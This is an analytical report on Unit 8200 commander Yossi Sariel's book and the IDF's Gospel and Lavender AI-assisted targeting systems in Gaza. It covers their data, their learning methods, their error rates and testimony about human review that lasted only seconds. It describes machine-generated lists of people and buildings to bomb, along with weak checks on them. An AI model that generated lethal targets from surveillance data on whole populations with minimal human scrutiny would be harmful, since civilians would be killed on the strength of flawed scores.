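# Yossi Sariel, Unit 8200 and Israel's AI-Assisted Targeting in Gaza

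## Yossi Sariel and his book The Human-Machine Team

Yossi Sariel is an Israeli intelligence officer who commanded Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), from February 2021 until he resigned in September 2024. The public learned his name only in April 2024, six months into the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. By then officers had told reporters about two systems that the IDF was using to decide what and whom to bomb: the Gospel, which they said recommends buildings, and Lavender, which they said scores people as suspected militants. Sariel had argued for systems of this general kind in *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), published under the name "Brigadier General Y.S."

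### The unit and the officer

Unit 8200 intercepts and analyses communications, breaks codes and carries out cyber operations. It belongs to the Military Intelligence Directorate, usually called by its Hebrew acronym, Aman. The unit dates from 1952 and has somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 members. It mainly collects intelligence. A separate research division in Aman interprets it, and other parts of the military carry out attacks. Sariel spends much of his book complaining about the barriers between these bodies.

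Sariel was born in Haifa in 1978, enlisted in 1997 and began as an intelligence and cyber officer in Unit 8200. He was then intelligence officer of the 91st Division, which guards the Lebanese border, head of the northern arena in the research division, intelligence officer of Central Command, which covers the West Bank, and head of Aman's operational division. His northern and West Bank posts influenced the book, whose main worked examples are rocket launchers in Lebanon and attackers who act alone. He took command of Unit 8200 on 28 February 2021, when his predecessor, Asaf Kochan, retired, though some accounts date his command from 2020 or earlier.

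He wrote the book before that, during a year of study at the National Defense University in Washington, where the United States trains senior officers and officials. He does not name the year, but the preface opens with the October 2018 shooting at a Pittsburgh synagogue and the latest works in the footnotes date from February 2019, so the text seems to be about two years older than his command. The book is a student's programme for reform, addressed to "nations and organizations" in general, and not an IDF doctrine paper. Some of the copy-editor's queries remain in the footnotes. Not all the ideas are his own. The footnotes draw heavily on an October 2018 issue of an Israeli journal of intelligence methodology, devoted to big data, whose contributors include a "Col. Y." and a "Lt.-Col. T.", which suggests that officers around him were already discussing these ideas.

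### The human bottleneck

The enemy Sariel has in mind is Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, which fired more than 4,000 rockets into Israel during the 33-day war of 2006. By his count, it had since acquired more than 100,000, hidden among homes in towns and villages, and planned to fire thousands a day in the next war. He is also unhappy with how Israel's wars have been ending, writing that the operations in Gaza over the previous 15 years brought no definitive results.

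In Sariel's theory of victory, an enemy gives up when every day of war leaves him worse off than the day before, and strikes from a distance now cause most of that harm. Such a campaign uses up targets quickly. Militaries enter a war with a target bank, a stored list of places and people on which they have prepared files for possible attack. Sariel objects that a few weeks or months after analysts identify a target, nobody can be sure it is still relevant, and that once the fighting starts, many of the entries have changed.

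He asks the reader to imagine 80,000 targets ready before the war and 1,500 new ones each day during it. He wants them "in context", meaning the military would know whether fighters were manning a launcher at a given moment and when a strike would do the least harm to civilians.

Sariel argues that people cannot work at that rate. Preparing 80,000 targets would take thousands of investigators several years, and adding staff in wartime would not help because "you still cannot produce enough targets per day." He writes that analysts are too slow at finding targets and processing data, that the link between those who know and those who fire is too weak, and that "decision-making to approve the targets" is also a human bottleneck.

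A slow search is a technical problem, but approval is slow partly because someone has to check whether the file is right and who else is in the building. Speeding up approval may mean checking less. Sariel lists the two together, as if they were the same kind of delay, and gives approval less attention than it deserves.

### How the target machine would work

The book's remedy is a "targets machine," a system that uses large amounts of data and machine learning (software that infers patterns from examples) to propose targets. Sariel compares it to Facebook's friend suggestions and explains step by step how to build it.

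Data comes first, and Sariel wants as much of it, and as many kinds, as possible. His list includes information on the battlefield and the population, visual material, cellular data, social media connections, pictures and the contacts in people's phones. Engineers then have to store all this so that a machine can link one item to another. He thinks this engineering work is harder than the science and blames it for many failed projects.

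The next step is to build a model based on "features", the attributes that the machine weighs. A few strong features would come from secret sources and link a piece of information to a location. Hundreds or thousands of weak ones would supplement them. Sariel's examples of weak features are being in a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, getting a new phone every few months, and changing address frequently. None of these means much alone, since many people with nothing to hide do all three. In his account, the model's power comes from the number and variety of features. The builders would calibrate it on a control group of known targets.

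They would then train it, test it on data not used in training, and adjust the weight of each feature. He writes of the test: "Usually a 70% or 80% match is good enough." He does not define a match. If the percentage is the share of proposed targets that turn out to be real, a list of 80,000 would contain between 16,000 and 24,000 mistakes. If it is the share of known launchers that the model finds, it does not show how many innocent places the model would also flag. Bombing a wrongly flagged place wastes a bomb at best, and at worst kills the people who live there. The book does not discuss what rate of false alarms would be acceptable.

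The last step is prediction, a word Sariel takes from a business book on AI, where it means filling in missing information. The machine's output is therefore a guess about the present. The machine would use what Israel already knows about Lebanon and Hezbollah to suggest new places where launchers may be hidden.

Sariel sees one serious difficulty, which is that machine learning needs thousands of past cases, while each war is unique and fought against an enemy who tries to confuse the machine. He proposes building the models on the data, which is plentiful, rather than on the characteristics of earlier wars. This is reasonable for a launcher that has sat in the same garage for years, but less convincing for signs such as a change of address, because once bombing begins a large part of the civilian population may be changing address too.

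### From places to people

In the book, Sariel uses the three signs to search for launchers, though read on their own they look like a method for scoring individuals. What a person does with a phone is a clue to what a house is used for. He writes that when targeting an enemy in war, one first marks the location and then turns to the people in it, whereas to stop terrorist attacks one often starts from a person and then tries to locate them.

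His second case study is of that other kind, and it is the one in which a machine marks people. In October 2015 Israel faced a run of stabbings and car-rammings by individuals who belonged to no cell and had sometimes decided on the attack that same day. Intelligence agencies had nothing to intercept. Sariel describes a procedure in four steps:

1. Humans set the limits and supply the characteristics of past attackers.
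2. Humans and machines together work out the characteristics of potential ones.
3. The machine goes through the data and names specific suspects.
4. Humans check these suspects and decide how to act.

He then claims that the method "helped us" prevent tens of such attacks every month. Unlike most of the book, which is written in the future tense, this claim describes something already in use. It can't be tested from the text, partly because attacks that did not take place are hard to count. Sariel also does not report how many people the machine flagged, how many of them had no intention of attacking anyone, or what happened to them.

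Both case studies depend on very large amounts of data. Intelligence services used to choose whom to watch, but Sariel thinks they should work like Google and strive to know "everything about everyone", so that an analyst can ask almost any question of the data. In one of his sample queries, an analyst searches for a person who spoke to someone in Iran, lives 100 metres from a suspicious place, was seen driving north in the past hour and did not sleep at home last night. To answer it, a service must already have records of the calls, movements and sleeping places of a great many people whom nobody suspects. Sariel acknowledges a danger to freedom, and remarks that Google knows far more about the public than Stalin ever did.

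### What the book leaves to humans

In *The Human-Machine Team*, Sariel proposes a partnership between people and machines. He writes that a machine can generate information better than people can, but cannot understand context and has neither feelings nor ethics. His model for the partnership is the *havruta*, a pair of students who improve each other's thinking by arguing over the Talmud. He retells the story of a rabbi who despairs of a new study partner because the partner only ever finds reasons to agree with him.

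The image is good, but the chapter on targets does not live up to it. Sariel asserts there that the results would be "mutual decisions" and that the team "helps monitor ethical issues". He does not specify who would check a proposed target, for how long, against what evidence, or with what power to refuse. At 1,500 new targets a day, the machine would deliver about one a minute around the clock. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 750 hours a day, or some 94 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, which a large army could find. Sariel never makes this calculation, and elsewhere he expects machines to take over more than half of cross-checking, the comparison of separate sources by which analysts decide whether to believe a report. He does not mention automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

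The law makes these omissions matter. Three rules of the laws of war govern any decision to attack:

- **Distinction** requires the attacker to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and in case of doubt the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It sets no fixed number.
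- **Precautions** oblige the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to call off a strike that proves unlawful.

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out all three. Israel has not joined the protocol but accepts the rules as customary law.

Sariel's wish to know when a launcher is clear of civilians fits the second and third rules well, and better information could help an army obey them, but he does not examine the rules themselves. Near the end of a chapter on organisational obstacles, he grants that war raises legal and ethical questions. He asks, "Are we going to take human lives based on AI?" and whether a military would attack a manned target "just because machine-learning decided" that the time and place were right. The chapter ends without answering them, and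 the next covers data storage and computing power. In a later chapter he calls for a system of laws and ethics, but his worries there are surveillance and the chance that China and Russia would sign up to rules and ignore them.

### Cloud companies as arms makers

None of this would run on the computers that intelligence agencies owned. Sariel argues that the agencies must move their data, including secret data, to the cloud, and that only companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large enough clouds. He treats the CIA's decision to use Amazon's cloud as a first step. He also wants a network that lets a machine combine classified material with the open internet while keeping outsiders out.

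Sariel recommends that governments do more than rent servers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. He wants them to build the kind of tie that the United States has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, private firms he regards as "in essence" part of the American security system. He estimates that security bodies buy about 20 per cent of their capabilities from outside, and he wants that share to be 80 per cent for digital capabilities. He says little about what a company would owe in return or whether it could object to how its services are used, though a cloud provider with customers all over the world has more reason to object than a maker of fighter jets.

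Sariel's advice on organisation was just as impatient, and he was soon able to try some of it. He wanted agencies to create new units to produce targets from big data, and intelligence bodies to give up their monopoly on information and let other forces search it directly. He thought that within five years machines could do more than 80 per cent of the work of the linguists who listen to and translate intercepted conversations. He advised leaders seeking innovation to use as little hierarchy as possible and keep the organisation in "near-chaos".

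### How the Guardian found the author

The identity of Unit 8200's serving commander is normally secret, but the Guardian published Sariel's name on 5 April 2024. Davies and McKernan (2024), in *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*, traced the Amazon edition to a private Google account in his name, along with its unique ID and links to the account's maps and calendar profiles. Misbar's *Investigative Journalists, Not Arab Hackers, Exposed the Commander of Israel's Intelligence Unit* (2024), which responded to a rumour that a hacker had unmasked him, explained that an e-mail address had exposed him. The book's copyright page gives readers a Gmail address that begins with "Yossi". According to Israel National News, the Guardian also confirmed his authorship with multiple sources.

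The IDF replied that the address was not Sariel's personal one and was used only for matters related to the book. It told the Israeli press that the exposure was a mistake and that it would examine it to prevent a repeat. The IDF did not dispute in either response that Sariel was the author.

Other evidence supports this identification. Days earlier, *Lavender*, an investigation by the magazine +972, had confirmed that the writer was the then commander of Unit 8200, without naming him. Two years before that, in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection*, Siman-Tov (2022) had credited "the commander of Unit 8200" with a remark about machines and big data that begins with the same words as a sentence in the book's opening summary. Siman-Tov had co-written an article cited in Sariel's footnotes, so Israeli specialists may have known all along who was behind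 the pseudonym.

Sariel's authorship is very well established, so the book is good evidence that, before he took command, he wanted machines to find far more targets from data on whole populations, and wanted less delay in approving them. He was also promoting an idea. Boing Boing's *UK media exposes name of Yossi Sariel* (2024) quotes a line in which Davies and McKernan saw in the book an ambition to become a "thought leader", and a writer with that ambition has reasons to make a proposal sound closer to working than it is. The book is weak evidence of how the IDF chose its targets in Gaza. Its chapters do not mention Gospel or Lavender by name, and its target machine is a design for finding launchers in Lebanon. Sariel describes only one system for marking people as already in use. It was meant to stop attacks by individuals, and he does not say how rigorous its human check was.

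## The Gospel: recommending buildings to bomb

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) resembles the target machine in Sariel's book more closely than any other system the IDF acknowledges. It searches intelligence data for places an armed group may be using, such as tunnels, rocket launchers and homes, and recommends them to an analyst. Unit 8200 developed it, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), which draws on posts on the IDF's website.

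### A shortage of targets

In earlier Gaza wars the Israeli air force ran out of known targets within a few weeks. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, writes in RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* that Israel announced a division in 2019 to solve this problem. Its hundreds of soldiers and analysts would build up a bank of targets before the next war. English-language reports call the division the targets division, the Target Directorate or the targets centre. The Gospel won an innovation award in 2020, and Brumfiel describes the award as one of the earliest public mentions of the Gospel.

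Both dates fall before Sariel took command of Unit 8200. The Washington Post credited him in a December 2024 investigation with championing the Gospel's development. He may have begun doing so in his earlier posts, but as commander he inherited a working division and an existing system.

The IDF first used the Gospel in combat in May 2021, during an 11-day war with Hamas. Brumfiel and the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) both report that it produced about 200 targets. The Washington Post cites a talk by an 8200 commander who said that data science had helped the IDF hit 450 targets, a figure that may include the work of other software. Israel struck 1,500 targets in that war, so by either count most of them came from other sources.

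The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, found that the training data for the system used in the 2021 trial included many examples of targets but none of places that analysts had examined and rejected, because the IDF had not kept them. A model trained this way has little chance to learn what an innocent building looks like. Sariel's design has a similar gap because it calibrates the machine on known targets. Blaise Misztal, the institute's vice president, told Brumfiel two years later that he hoped the IDF had fixed the problem.

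### From data to an approved strike

The military keeps data from intercepted communications, satellite footage, social networks and other sources in a store known as "the pool". According to The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, hundreds of algorithms make predictions from this data and feed them into the Gospel, which analysts can query. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said this kind of search cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

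It is not publicly known how the Gospel combines these estimates into a recommendation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) offers a reconstruction "for argument's sake", in which the IDF has many tagged reports about one militant and the same location recurs in them. This would resemble the weak features in Sariel's book. An obvious flaw is that if several reports came from the same phone, the repetition would look like confirmation when it is not.

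The human stages are better documented, at least as rules. According to the fullest official description, which the IDF (2024) published in June of that year, the Gospel suggests physical objects that may be linked to an armed group. An analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from that particular attack.

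The Washington Post's sources described a similar routine before the war, with two independent sources for each finding and validation by a senior officer and a military lawyer. But during the war, they said, about 300 soldiers staffed the target operation around the clock, and vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Analysts could open the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders were not told whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so the people with the most authority to refuse a target had less reason to question it.

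The target file for a home also includes a collateral damage estimate, the number of civilians the military expects the strike to kill. Software helps produce this estimate from drone footage and phone connections to cell towers. One soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had orders to use a cruder method for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones in a district to estimate how many people were there, then divided that estimate by the district's normal population. If a building's estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less, the system showed a green light and the file could go to a commander.

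In a block that normally houses 100 people, green could still mean 25 people at home. The soldier objected that the method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. A district average also can't show whether the remaining residents have crowded into one building. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

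### What intelligence officers told +972

Much of the public argument about the Gospel began on 30 November 2023, when +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly published the investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’*. It draws on seven anonymous current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, some of whom were describing earlier wars.

They divided air strike targets into four classes. Tactical targets are conventional ones, such as armed cells, weapons stores and rocket launchers. Underground targets are mainly tunnels, some of which run beneath homes. Power targets are high-rises and public buildings, including universities, banks and government offices. The last class is private homes that the military destroys to kill one resident.

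The IDF itself uses the term "power targets". Its spokesperson said on 11 October 2023 that they made up 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets, or about half. There had been nine in the whole of the 2021 war. Their purpose is disputed. Three sources who had worked on earlier strikes of this kind said the aim was to make civilians pressure Hamas, and one recalled instructions to look for high-rises where half a floor could be tied to the group. The IDF said it was hitting operational headquarters and other assets inside neighbourhoods that served Hamas. The purpose matters legally because an army may attack a building for its military use but not to frighten the people who live in it.

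A former official said that every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it. If so, software that searches for links to Hamas will find them almost anywhere, and deciding what counts as a sufficient link matters more than how well the software searches.

The sources said that in earlier wars the military emptied these buildings before destroying them, using phone calls and warning missiles, and checked by drone that people had left. Those who compiled the files could therefore assume that nobody would die. +972 found at least two residential high-rises that Israel brought down without warning in October 2023. Residents said about 120 people lay under the ruins of one, the 12-storey Al-Taj building. The magazine assumed, but could not confirm, that these high-rises were power targets. The IDF replied that it gave warnings when circumstances allowed, including more than 25,000 live phone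 conversations. If a file assumes an evacuation, its estimate of zero deaths is no longer valid when the military gives no warning.

The officers connected the Gospel most directly with the fourth class. They said it recommends homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad live. Most senior figures go underground when a war starts, they said, so the system allows the army to find the homes of junior ones. A recommendation to bomb such a home depends on a judgement about a person. According to UN data cited by +972, 312 families had lost ten or more members by 11 November 2023, compared with 20 in the 2014 war.

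The sources said the rules on civilian deaths had also changed. According to one, a directive called "Collateral Damage 5" allowed officers to strike every target whose file listed an estimate of five or fewer civilian deaths. Another said that in previous operations, strikes on houses with that estimate were approved only if a senior commander lived there. Sources also described a case in which the command knowingly accepted hundreds of civilian deaths to kill one top Hamas commander.

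The United States also used a fixed limit, a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", in Iraq and Afghanistan, as Sylvia notes in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. Such a limit can work as a safeguard if it only marks the point at which an officer must ask a superior. The source who described the directive understood it as permission to act on the whole category. That is hard to reconcile with proportionality, because five deaths may be excessive for one target but not for another. The IDF says that its procedures forbid strikes "on a category basis".

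One source who had worked in the targets division said staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist, had no time to examine them closely, and felt their superiors judged them by how many they produced. A former officer, who supplied the phrase in the investigation's title, said the emphasis was on quantity over quality. Both critics are anonymous, but the official account describes a similar pace. Bob (2023) visited the division's headquarters in spring 2023 and reported as an achievement, in *Inside the IDF's Intelligence Target Bank Headquarters*, that the division could confirm a new target in three minutes instead of 24 hours. He added that the IDF believed its standards were higher than ever.

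### Counting the targets

The best-known figures on the Gospel's speed come from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff. He told the Israeli outlet Ynet in 2023 that the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war "this machine" produced 100 a day. The 2021 rate is about 730 times the earlier rate.

Other estimates are far lower. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told Brumfiel that 20 officers might find 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and its associated systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is at least 50 times faster. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023) reports a tenfold rise since 2019, from 10 approved targets in ten days to about 100.

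These numbers can't all measure the same thing. The machine Kochavi described was the whole division, with its hundreds of staff. At 100 targets a day, it would have produced 1,100 over 11 days, well above the 200 usually credited to the Gospel. He also seems to have compared a slow year with a very busy week.

Strike totals are firmer, since they come mostly from the military. These are the figures that +972 compiled for the major Gaza wars, with daily averages worked out from them:

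| War | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 7 October to 10 November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Israel struck about three times as many targets a day in late 2023 as in 2021. This increase cannot simply be attributed to the Gospel, because Israel was already using the system in 2021, and struck fewer targets a day then than in 2012, before the system existed. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, bombs and what commanders are willing to hit.

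Many targets came from sources other than wartime software. According to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, the division entered the war with several thousand on file, so the IDF could have carried out much or all of the first five days' bombing, including of power targets, from those files. The Gospel may have helped to compile some of them. The IDF's *Operational Update* (2023), which announced the total of 15,000, also mentions targets to which infantry guided the attackers. Ynetnews puts the division's wartime output at about 150 targets a day, or roughly 4,000 by early November, when Israel had struck some 12,000. At about the same time, a senior intelligence official told The Jerusalem Post that the military was generating and striking 90 per cent of its AI-assisted targets in real time. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the sources counted targets differently.

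The error could also be in the opposite direction, because the Gospel may have recommended many places that the military never bombed. Brumfiel found it unclear how many of its recommendations the military had acted on. The share of recommendations that analysts rejected would be more informative than any strike total, although a low share could mean either that the software was accurate or that the analysts were inattentive.

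The Washington Post's account of the Gospel's contribution is more modest than Kochavi's and more convincing. Two people familiar with the operation said the target bank ran low after the first wave of bombing, and the Gospel quickly supplied hundreds of new targets, which let the campaign continue without a break. By this account, the system removed the shortage of targets that had slowed Israel's earlier wars.

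### The IDF's case

The IDF first promoted the Gospel's ability to produce targets quickly, and later played it down. In a statement on 2 November 2023, it said the system uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and that these allow precise attacks with great damage to the enemy and minimal harm to others. By June 2024, after months of criticism, it was describing the Gospel and Lavender as "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence and cannot select or generate targets on their own. The two statements can both be true if "target" means a proposal in the first and an approved target in the second.

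The IDF has a serious argument that an analyst who sees all the relevant information should make fewer mistakes than one who sees a fraction of it. World Israel News' *With 12,000 terrorist positions struck, IDF using AI to locate Gaza targets* (2023) reported the IDF's claim that the system also takes sites off the list, for instance when civilians have moved in or an armed group has left. Sariel wanted targets "in context" for much the same reason. The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage", and an intelligence official said that an officer must approve every recommendation.

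The IDF has not published the evidence needed to check this, such as error rates with and without the software. Its own spokesperson, Daniel Hagari, said of the early bombing on 9 October that the emphasis was on damage and not accuracy. The air force's chief of staff said that every attack had a legitimate military target, but that the force had hit whole neighbourhoods on a large scale.

Total deaths can also rise even when the information about each target improves. The Jerusalem Post explained approvingly that the division could now pursue low-level militants whom nobody would previously have bothered to look for. Those extra strikes add to the total if each kills a few civilians.

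### Sylvia's change of view

Sylvia was initially sceptical of the technology. In his first commentary, published in February 2024, he doubted that even the IDF had a system that could weigh data from many sources, build a complete target and estimate civilian deaths. He argued that commanders would not trust such a system, and that the cross-checking they demanded would use up some of the time it saved. He thought it much more likely that software found patterns in the intelligence and people created the targets. He did not think this excused the IDF, because it meant that humans had approved every strike with near-complete knowledge of the consequences, and that military lawyers had signed off on each target.

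By July 2024 he had partly changed his mind, mainly about how much to trust the people checking the systems. Later reporting, especially on Lavender, had "challenged many assumptions", and he now doubted that lawyers had rigorously examined every strike. He concluded that the IDF had used AI to expand and speed up its targeting instead of refining it. He was still unsure what the systems could do, because the IDF had not opened them to outsiders.

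One of his reasons was the number of targets struck, which is weaker evidence of haste than it looks. If all 300 soldiers in the target operation worked eight-hour shifts, they would have had more than five person-hours for each of the 429 targets struck per day. Not all of them were vetting targets, and rejected proposals also take time, but the testimony that reviews lasted minutes is better evidence than the totals.

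In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia (2025) kept to his revised view. He classed the Gospel as a decision-support system for fixed targets such as buildings. He added that the IDF did not appear to be studying its strikes afterwards to correct its models.

Little has come out since about the Gospel in particular. Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* describes extensive use of AI in the 2026 fighting in Iran and Lebanon, but the officer it quotes was talking about systems that give headquarters, pilots and ground troops the same data. The IDF's own explanation, updated on 19 October 2026, still describes the Gospel in the present tense as an aid to analysts, and gives no figures for how many suggestions the system makes or how many are wrong.

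## Lavender: scoring people as suspected militants

Officers said that the Gospel recommends the homes of junior militants as targets, which requires first identifying those militants. Officers who used Lavender said it did much of this work in the early weeks of the war. They said it gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The IDF says that Lavender is a database and that it uses no AI to make such predictions.

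The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the tool on 3 April 2024 in *Lavender*, his investigation for +972 and Local Call. He had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. He shared their testimony with the Guardian in advance, so the Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) relies on the same six witnesses, though it adds background and lawyers' opinions.

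### The officers' account

In earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the military could kill at home even if civilians were present. An officer researched each case by hand, checking the man's role, where he lived and when he was home. After 7 October, the sources said, the military extended the category to members of Hamas's military wing of any rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, and officers could not research tens of thousands of people by hand.

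Four of the six sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 men. That was a peak, and the total changed with the threshold score officers chose. A senior officer called B. said that on days without enough targets, they attacked at a lower threshold.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that about 90 per cent had been marked correctly. The military then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the voice on the phone was male, because the armed wings have no women. This check could not identify men whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

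Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or a little over three weeks for 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts. That was possible, though slow for an air force that wanted new targets every night.

Officers then entered the marked names into tracking software. One program, Where's Daddy?, follows people's phones and alerts an operator when a marked person enters a given place, often the family home. One source added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function but confirmed no other technical details.

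Three sources said the military saved its expensive bombs by using only unguided ones on junior suspects, which usually meant destroying the whole house. Two said the military permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect. For a battalion or brigade commander, it sometimes permitted more than 100.

An alert could be hours old by the time the bomb fell. In one case from the investigation, which Transcend reprinted in full, officers understood that a man was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. The sources also said the military skipped its usual post-strike checks when the target was a junior suspect. Officers often did not learn whether the man had died, so they learned little from the strikes about how good the list was.

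The witnesses disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted. One said it took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Another said that officers did not start tracking everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when ground troops were in Gaza. If the first witness is right, the bombing was nearly over when the military approved Lavender's sweeping use. The number of people who died because of a Lavender score is therefore very uncertain. The scores certainly led to far fewer than 37,000 strikes, since Israel had struck 15,000 targets of all kinds by 10 November.

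### Learning from known members

The most useful technical evidence comes from a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", the head of AI at Unit 8200. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch infers that this was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. That inference calls for some caution, because Abraham describes Lavender as developed for the war that began in 2023.

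Human Rights Watch identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. A spam filter normally learns from e-mails that people have marked as spam and others they have marked as legitimate. An intelligence service has a list of people it believes to be militants, but no list of confirmed civilians. Everyone else is "unlabelled", a mixture of a great many civilians and some militants it has not found.

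The machine compares the known members with everyone else to find features that are more common among the members. It then scores each unlabelled person by how closely they resemble the members. Officers rank the scores and set a threshold above which a person counts as a suspect. The signs in Sariel's book, such as sharing a chat group with a militant, could serve as features, but nobody outside the military knows which ones Lavender uses.

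Resembling a known member is not the same as being a member. The two are connected by a simple formula if the known members are a fair sample of all members. Call the share of members that the service already knows *c*. For people with any given set of features:

chance of being a known member = *c* × chance of being a member

If the service has identified half of all members, and 30 per cent of the people with a certain call pattern are on its list, then 60 per cent of the people with that pattern are members. The formula does not hold when the service has identified a much larger share of some kinds of member than of others. By B.'s account, this was true of Israel, which had followed commanders and neglected the junior fighters whom Lavender was supposed to find. A junior fighter's phone records may look more like his civilian brother's than his commander's.

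The training examples may also have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. This would lead Lavender to give other civil defence workers high scores. The officers reported that Lavender did flag police and civil defence workers, along with militants' relatives and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

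Lavender also flagged people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. thought most of the errors happened this way, when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A higher threshold would not do much to prevent these errors, because the phone's history really is a militant's.

### What 90 per cent accuracy means

If the sample was representative, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000. We can assess how good such a machine would be by assuming that Gaza had 510,000 men who were not members (an illustrative figure, not an official count) and that everyone it wrongly marked was among them. The right-hand column shows the result if the machine wrongly marked twice as many of these men and found no additional members.

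| | Error rate in the sample | False-positive rate doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Members correctly marked | 33,300 | 33,300 |
| Non-members wrongly marked | 3,700 | 7,400 |
| Total marked | 37,000 | 40,700 |
| Share of the list that is correct | 90% | 82% |
| Share of all non-members wrongly marked | 0.7% | 1.5% |

In the left-hand column, the machine correctly classifies more than 99 per cent of non-members, but one in ten people on its list is still a mistake because non-members so greatly outnumber members. If the share of non-members it wrongly flags rises by less than one percentage point, the share of mistakes on the list rises from 10 to 18 per cent. Lowering the threshold would normally also add some real members, which would make this increase smaller. Still, a 90 per cent result at one threshold is little guide to the list's accuracy on a day when officers lowered the threshold.

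How the checkers defined a correct identification matters more than the sample size. With 300 people, chance alone would move the result by only about three percentage points in either direction. According to the investigation, the checkers tested for "affiliation with Hamas", while B. understood the 10 per cent to be people outside its military wing. A police officer is affiliated with the Hamas government but is normally a civilian under the laws of war. If the checkers counted such people as correct identifications, more than a tenth of the list were civilians.

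### The IDF's reply

The IDF published its full response to the Guardian on its website. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm.

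Later reporting supports the word "database". *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation by Kingsley and colleagues (2024), drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Sixteen of them described databases, including one code-named Lavender, that list suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. A database can store scores that a separate model has calculated, so officers could be using "Lavender" to mean the model and database together, while the IDF uses it to mean the database alone.

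The IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is much harder to accept. Fourteen months earlier, the head of AI at Unit 8200 had described such a tool to a university audience. The denial might be literally true if the unit had since retired the tool, but the IDF did not say that it had.

Each side's account of the human checks seems to be right about part of the military. At least eight officers told Kingsley that verification varied from unit to unit. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in the armed wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

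Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, had suggested something similar in Opinio Juris. He argued that the IDF was describing what the tools were designed to do, while the officers were describing how people used them. This explains much of the contradiction between their accounts, but not all of it. Abraham's sources said the military had given them permission to skip the checks, not that careless analysts had ignored the directives. Neither investigation quotes a written order giving that permission.

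In a comment beneath Elliott's article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that reports built on unnamed sources deserve extreme caution, and that an army need not have a lawyer review every target file. His objection about the sources was reasonable in April 2024, when there were only six. It became weaker after the Times interviewed many more people and reviewed dozens of military records, although some of those people may have been among the original six.

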